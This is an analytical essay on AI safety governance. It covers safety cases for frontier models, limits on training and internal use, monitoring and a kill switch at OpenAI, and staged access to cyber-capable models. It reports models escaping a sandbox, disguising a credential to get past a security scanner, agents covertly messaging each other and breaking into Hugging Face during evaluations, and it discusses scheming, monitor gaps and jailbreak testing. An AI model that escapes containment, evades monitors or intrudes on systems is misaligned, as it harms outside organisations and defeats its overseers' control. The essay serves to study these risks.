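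The proposal is based on nuclear regulation, which requires the designers of a US reactor to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A regulator setting a comparable limit for AI would have to define the event, the period and the activity that the limit covers. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is much stricter if it applies to a model's whole lifetime than if it applies to each year. If it applies to each model separately, 20 models that just meet it could together pose a risk of about 1 in 5,000.

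The regulator would also need a way to convert test results into a probability. Reactor engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the steps between a model's answer and an epidemic. The analysis may also be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked something and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the calculated figure. A very low limit is therefore meaningful only if reviewers can be almost certain that the argument is sound.

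British safety law avoids some of this difficulty by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues see this as a way to deal with AI risks so severe that multiplying harm by probability gives an unusable answer, as when someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss. However, a developer could meet this standard with a model that is still too dangerous to release. Other industries often combine the principle with an upper limit on risk that no company may exceed.

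### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's test results showed it did not have both.

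In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case with little contact with DeepMind. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. But they found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

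Barrett and colleagues considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the necessary stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best in the tests.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight example is weak because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both events were accidents, while DeepMind's case appears to cover only harm from a model with the wrong goals. But such a model could make a change like CrowdStrike's on purpose, and one change might be enough if the model had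 enough access. DeepMind therefore needed evidence that its oversight would catch that change, and the reviewers found little more than a comparison with the oversight of human employees.

### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in 2025, is a similar document about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It describes itself as practice for duties that Anthropic's own policy might later impose. The report considers nine ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably conceal its actions during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

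METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but argued that the model might act on simple bad motives without writing them down where a monitor could read them. Anthropic had initially told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR listed six significant disagreements in an earlier draft and three in the final version.

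Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed, but was uncertain about a claim the case relied on, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR did not trust to reveal dangerous new abilities.

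METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about the model, but METR would have had to decide without it if Anthropic had needed METR's approval before release.

METR criticised the use of survey evidence again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a broader Anthropic report. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. Anthropic's claims in that report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

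### Criticisms and replies

Writing a safety case may strengthen a developer's bias towards evidence that favours release, because the writer starts with the conclusion. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases worsen people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to how AI developers have adapted the method. Aircraft engineers start the safety case during design and use it to find hazards they can still remove. AI researchers tend to propose writing one after training, when the main argument is that testers have found nothing wrong. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" if it is written merely to approve a decision the company has already made. The reply is convincing about when to start, but starting earlier may help AI developers less, because they know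 much less than aircraft engineers about which design choices will make their product safe.

Another remedy is to have someone argue that the model is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" against DeepMind's argument, trying to show that Gemini was not safe to deploy. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But engineers originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, so those rejections are only weak evidence against using both.

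Reviewers also struggle to quantify the strength of an argument. Two members of Barrett's team tried to estimate how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if its claims were true than if they were false. They found the exercise helpful but its outputs "not directly useful", and the team published only verbal ratings because the probabilities were too subjective. If experts cannot agree on rough numbers for individual tests, they are unlikely to agree on whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early safety cases use capability thresholds instead and move towards direct estimates of risk as methods improve. This is more practical, but someone still has to judge how much risk remains below each threshold.

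Reviewers may also depend on the company they are reviewing. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of its Opus 4.6 report. According to METR, Anthropic only had it reword one minor point to protect confidential information, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. In the 2025 review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, and could interview only one employee to check the company's answers. METR still found errors that Anthropic then corrected, so a dependent reviewer can be useful. But Anthropic had volunteered for the review, and the same arrangement would offer much less protection against a developer that wanted to mislead its reviewer.

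Thorough review also takes time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Barrett's six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments. Working full-time, they might have finished in three weeks, but DeepMind would still have needed time to reply, and the reviewers would have needed time to check its answers. Nuclear regulators often avoid some of this delay by commenting on early drafts while a plant is still in development. AI reviewers could do the same if developers gave them access before training was complete.

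## Limits on training and internal use

A review just before release can prevent only the harm that release would cause. By then, the developer has already trained the model, run many tests on it and often let its own staff use it. METR argued for earlier limits in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025).

METR pointed out that pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model could harm the public before it has any customers. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. Testing before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to stop misuse or misbehaviour during internal use.

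METR considered training a model less reversible than using it internally or releasing it through the company's own service. A developer can end the other dangers of internal use by switching the model off, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, secure the weights and monitor internal use. It also wanted developers to publish how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release necessary.

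METR's argument shows that internal risks exist, but not how large they are. An internal model has far fewer users than a public one, and the developer knows who they are and can cut off their access. Limits before release also slow research, including safety research. In 2026, several developers discovered that their models had acted outside their instructions during testing or internal use. This risk had been the hardest part of METR's argument to assess.

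### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described its experience with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Under the public benchmark's instructions, entrants were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

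In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner. A control that checks one action at a time can miss such behaviour, because each step may look acceptable on its own.

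OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

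Limited access helped here, because OpenAI could observe the model and withdraw it before many people depended on it. The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI tested them on the sort of failure it had designed them to catch and rated the severity of the misses itself. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments.

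### The Hugging Face intrusion

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff discovered that other OpenAI models had probably broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May. Agents in training had limited access to an internal service for installing software. They found they could use it to leave messages for one another, and later to reach the internet.

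OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times before the intrusion. One team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline and began repairs. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

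The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Their evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers online and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, using login credentials they had found online and previously unknown flaws. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

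Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two incidents the next day. OpenAI therefore discovered its role nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after agents first used the software service to reach the internet.

OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning during many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, because testers wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

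A release gate would not have prevented the intrusion, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models with Critical capability, and the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The intrusion also began during the kind of test that a release gate depends on. Developers who follow METR's advice to test models earlier will run dangerous tests on models they understand less well, so they need containment and monitoring in place before the tests begin.

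KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar failures at other developers from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said an error by an outside testing company had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies the previous May. These cases make it hard to blame one careless company, but they are little help in judging how likely theft or misuse by staff is, because in each case the model attacked an outside company during a test without anyone telling it to.

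### How OpenAI changed the default

OpenAI's staff applied release by default to internal work on 27 June, when they let the evaluation continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. After the intrusion, OpenAI reversed this rule for many research jobs. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

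In August, OpenAI applied the same approach to Astra and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training and tests. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and a significant number of other jobs could not resume until staff had moved them to more isolated systems. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on the time needed to meet the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

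Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of AI development over safety concerns. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI stopped only a specific group of high-risk training runs and tests, while product work, most deployment and most research continued.

OpenAI also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers. These check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored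 models.

The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the evaluation continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. But up to an hour could still pass between detection and a pause, which is as long as the long-running model took to escape its sandbox.

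Stopping by default is practical only if false alarms are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the monitors check a million sessions a day and wrongly issue the most serious alert for one in 100,000. Staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, each within half an hour. At one in 1,000, they would face 1,000 false alarms a day, and would either stop a large part of the company's research or learn to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI has not published its actual false alarm rate.

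OpenAI tested the new system by replaying records of the July incident. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The test also didn't show how staff would have responded, and the people who received the June alert had decided to let the evaluation run.

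### The September pause

A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. BusinessToday reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to discover what its agents were doing.

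Containment failed again two months after OpenAI began strengthening it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI had previously judged each job separately, but this time it stopped a whole class of work because of one failure. It lost 11 days of training on its best models, but staff had time to check whether other runs had the same fault.

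### What must qualify before it runs

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model from continuing. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the number is still valid. If a monitor or staff member has cancelled the number, the model produces nothing more for that job. A cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores recent permissions to avoid checking every request afresh. If Control Room itself fails, it rejects all requests, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The Insider reported that this rule already covered research on frontier models and would soon cover the rest.

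OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. This extends a method for justifying releases to work that the public never sees. The table combines these rules with the safety reviews and other conditions that OpenAI described on 18 November, and shows which work can still run by default.

| Work at OpenAI | What must happen before it starts | What can then continue by default |
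|---|---|---|
| **Research in which a model acts as an agent** | OpenAI approves a safety case and issues a job number | The job, until staff or a monitor stop it |
| **Other research that uses a model's output** | OpenAI issues a job number | The job, without a safety case |
| **Training of frontier models** | Staff cut off live internet access and set up monitoring | Training, unless the model reaches the internet, which triggers an automatic pause |
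| **Use by employees** | The model passes tests of its behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | Work with access to the internet and company systems, under monitoring |
| **Public release** | The model passes further tests, and staff examine alerts from internal use | Use by customers, with safeguards |

The strictest conditions apply to agents, which is reasonable given what happened in July. A model that only writes text for a researcher to read has fewer ways to break into another company. But as Raj describes it, the safety-case rule covers the decision to train a more capable model only if the training involves a model acting as an agent. *Pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, usually does not. METR wanted developers to avoid training models that their safeguards could not handle, but a rule about agents would apply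 only after the developer had created such a model.

The new rule will change little if staff can get a safety case approved by filling in a standard form. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether protections are sufficient, so no particular case is guaranteed a review. The monitoring is also limited by how much a model's reasoning reveals, and GPT-6 Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's.

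OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the August changes but gave no figure. It moved staff from other work to security and safety. Safety research also had to wait for the new systems, though OpenAI gave it priority. A developer has to run its models to study why they misbehave, so a long pause sets back safety research as well as the business.

### Anthropic's delays

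Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Besides holding back releases, Anthropic postponed the full internal use of one model and the pretraining of its next model. It also adopted a trial rule that slows the use of new models to build their successors.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic would extend the six-week delay to pretraining if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number means little without knowing how serious the issues were. Scripps News adds that the company was setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft. Because a model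 cannot be stolen before it exists, acting before training matters most for this danger.

Under the trial rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. There is some reason for concern. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

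The rule would delay Anthropic by less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one does, Anthropic loses the equivalent of 14 × (1 − 1/*r*) days of work with the new model. The delay would be seven days for a model that doubles the speed of research and just over one day for a model that raises it by 10%. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cause a delay of 30 to 45 days if the new model doubled the speed.

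In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would reach the level of capability that concerns him. Six waits would total 84 days, and the time lost would be 42 days if each generation doubled the speed of research. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström's argument is stronger if the purpose is to slow AI progress substantially. Two weeks could still help Anthropic's staff find faults in a model before it influences its successors, if they spend the time looking.

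The waiting rule is also weaker than a safety gate because the model does not have to pass a test. After two weeks, the rule lets Anthropic use the model however little its staff have learned about it. OpenAI, by contrast, sets no minimum delay but requires an approved safety case before a job can run. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is closer to a gate, since the company says it will extend the delay if its precautions are not good enough, but it has not said what would be good enough.

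### What outsiders can verify

People outside these companies can verify much more about the Hugging Face intrusion than about the new limits. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour independently. But the details came out slowly. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and details that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure.

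Control Room is harder to assess. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped work. The 35 seconds also start only at the instruction to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which was almost all of the response time in July.

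Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic decides when its preparations are sufficient and what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The essay concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in the document for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR could check more than the public can, since it has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, but it did so at the company's invitation.

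Internal failures are easy to keep private because there may be no customers to notice them. KTVU reports that Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. At OpenAI, employees can propose publishing an incident, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, the company's agents escaped from testing environments. The state is asking a court to order safeguards, which would legally require some limits on internal work that OpenAI could not relax by itself.

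## Staged access

Under *staged access*, a developer opens a model to successively wider groups of outside users and checks the results between stages. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 mainly by publishing larger and larger versions. In 2026, developers more often kept a model on their own computers and varied who could use it and what it would refuse to do.

A small first stage can justify a release that would otherwise be too risky, but only if the early users are likely to expose the danger. In the earlier example, the model has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous, so a developer that puts *H* at 50 times *B* (a cut-off of 2.0%) should hold it. Suppose the developer instead gives the model to a group that would account for 1% of the benefit and 1% of the harm, and that this trial would expose a dangerous model 70% of the time, with no false alarms. If the trial exposes no danger,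 the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 1.4%, and the developer can release it to everyone. The trial's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit by only about 0.013*B*. But if the trial would expose a dangerous model only half the time, a clean result leaves the probability at 2.3%, which is still too high.

### The levels of access

Irene Solaiman, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, later set out a scale of six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or chat window, access through an API (an interface that lets users' own programs send requests), downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Gradual or staged release is a way of moving along this scale.

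A developer also decides whether access is public or *gated*, meaning limited to users it approves. Gating works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can track users and cut them off. It works poorly for downloads, since approved users can pass on copies. In 2022, Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by hosting it before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

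The table simplifies the scale. The conditions in the last column are suggestions and not part of Solaiman's framework.

| Stage | Who gets in | What the developer can observe | What it can reverse | What should open the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully closed** | Its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | All access, unless someone steals the weights | Tests and internal use reveal no danger that a few partners could not contain |
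| **Gated, on its servers** | Chosen or vetted users | Requests and answers, within privacy terms | Future access, but not what users have already learned or made | The safeguards withstand skilled outside attackers, and defenders have had time to prepare |
| **Public, on its servers** | Anyone with an account | The same, with less knowledge of who the users are | Future access | The model would be safe enough even without its safeguards |
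| **Downloadable or fully open** | Anyone with a copy | Little beyond what users publish | Almost nothing | No wider stage remains |

As a model becomes more open, outsiders can study it more thoroughly and the developer loses control over its use. Solaiman also warns that when a company gates access, it keeps making decisions that concentrate power in its own hands. Stages have no standard length, though she notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

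### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

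Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It also lacked safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to try new ones on a less capable Opus model before using them on models as powerful as Mythos. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

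Anthropic first gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos may have failed on the day the model was announced. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access that day and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training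 company.

Both articles rely on Bloomberg, which cited documents and a person familiar with the matter, so they do not confirm each other. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. If Bloomberg was right, the group still had access two weeks after the announcement. A developer can in principle cut off a user of a hosted model, but only after it notices them.

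### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (22 May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of them in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6.

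Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% deserved the rating.

Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14%). It still had another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity to report. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported across 281 projects and 97 patched (6%).

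Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found something "fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details.

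Schneier's description fits the open-source figures but not Mozilla's. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but that reason does not apply to a count of the flaws each partner has repaired, which would help outsiders judge whether the delay was working. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations warning that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

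### The decision to launch Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements, and most were organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The post also says a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that Anthropic and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop".

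A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged Fable 5's safeguards strong enough and released the model to the public. Existing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival's model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

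The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic may have lowered one of its requirements. On 2 June, it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were deliberately imprecise, and sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. By accepting more wrongly blocked requests, it could launch before it had worked out how to make strong safeguards precise.

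Anthropic's evidence came mostly from people trying to break the safeguards. A public bounty programme produced no *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside partner tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic accepted that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that its staff could catch them before anyone used them widely. To help staff do this, it began keeping all business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, which reduces those customers' privacy.

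Commercial pressure may also have influenced the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in the safeguards.

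The restricted stage had lasted 63 days. Under the industry's usual rule, a finder keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can repair it, so even a flaw reported on 7 April would have had until 6 July. Fable 5 therefore came out before defenders had finished using their head start. The remaining flaws would do little harm as long as the safeguards held, since the public version would not help anyone exploit them. If the safeguards failed, attackers would have a powerful tool and a large supply of unrepaired software. Anthropic could still switch the model off, and it later temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

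In August, Anthropic found a way to let more people benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and give the user only a particular result, such as a suggested repair. A user who cannot send the model instructions is much less able to steer it towards an attack. On 6 October, Anthropic added three tiers of direct access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access.

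### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

Anthropic began with organisations whose software many others depend on, while OpenAI let defenders apply and gave them more freedom as it learned more about them. OpenAI's first such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

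By May, the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack that a defender could use to check a repair. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, wrote a program for attacking live targets and tried it on a local test system. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

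| Programme | Who can enter | What users gain | Numbers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted Access for Cyber** | Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked | Fewer refusals when finding flaws, analysing malware or testing repairs | In April, OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| **GPT-5.5-Cyber** | Defenders of critical infrastructure who pass stricter checks | Help with authorised attacks on systems, to test their defences | OpenAI announced a limited preview without a number |
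| **Daybreak** | Verified defenders in government and business | Main models in the Blue tier, specialised cyber models in the Red tier | Thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations |
| **GPT-Rosalind** | Organisations doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, with good oversight and secure systems | A model specialised in biology and drug discovery | OpenAI's launch announcement gives none |

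Even with lowered safeguards, verified defenders cannot get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. From June, individuals who used the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, to stop criminals from taking over approved accounts. The same month, ITPro reported that the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber would stay in limited release.

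In August, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and set up the Blue and Red tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Many defenders had been running into refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI later said Daybreak included 2,000 organisations, about ten times as many as Project Glasswing had in June. The comparison is loose, because many Daybreak members may use only the less sensitive tier.

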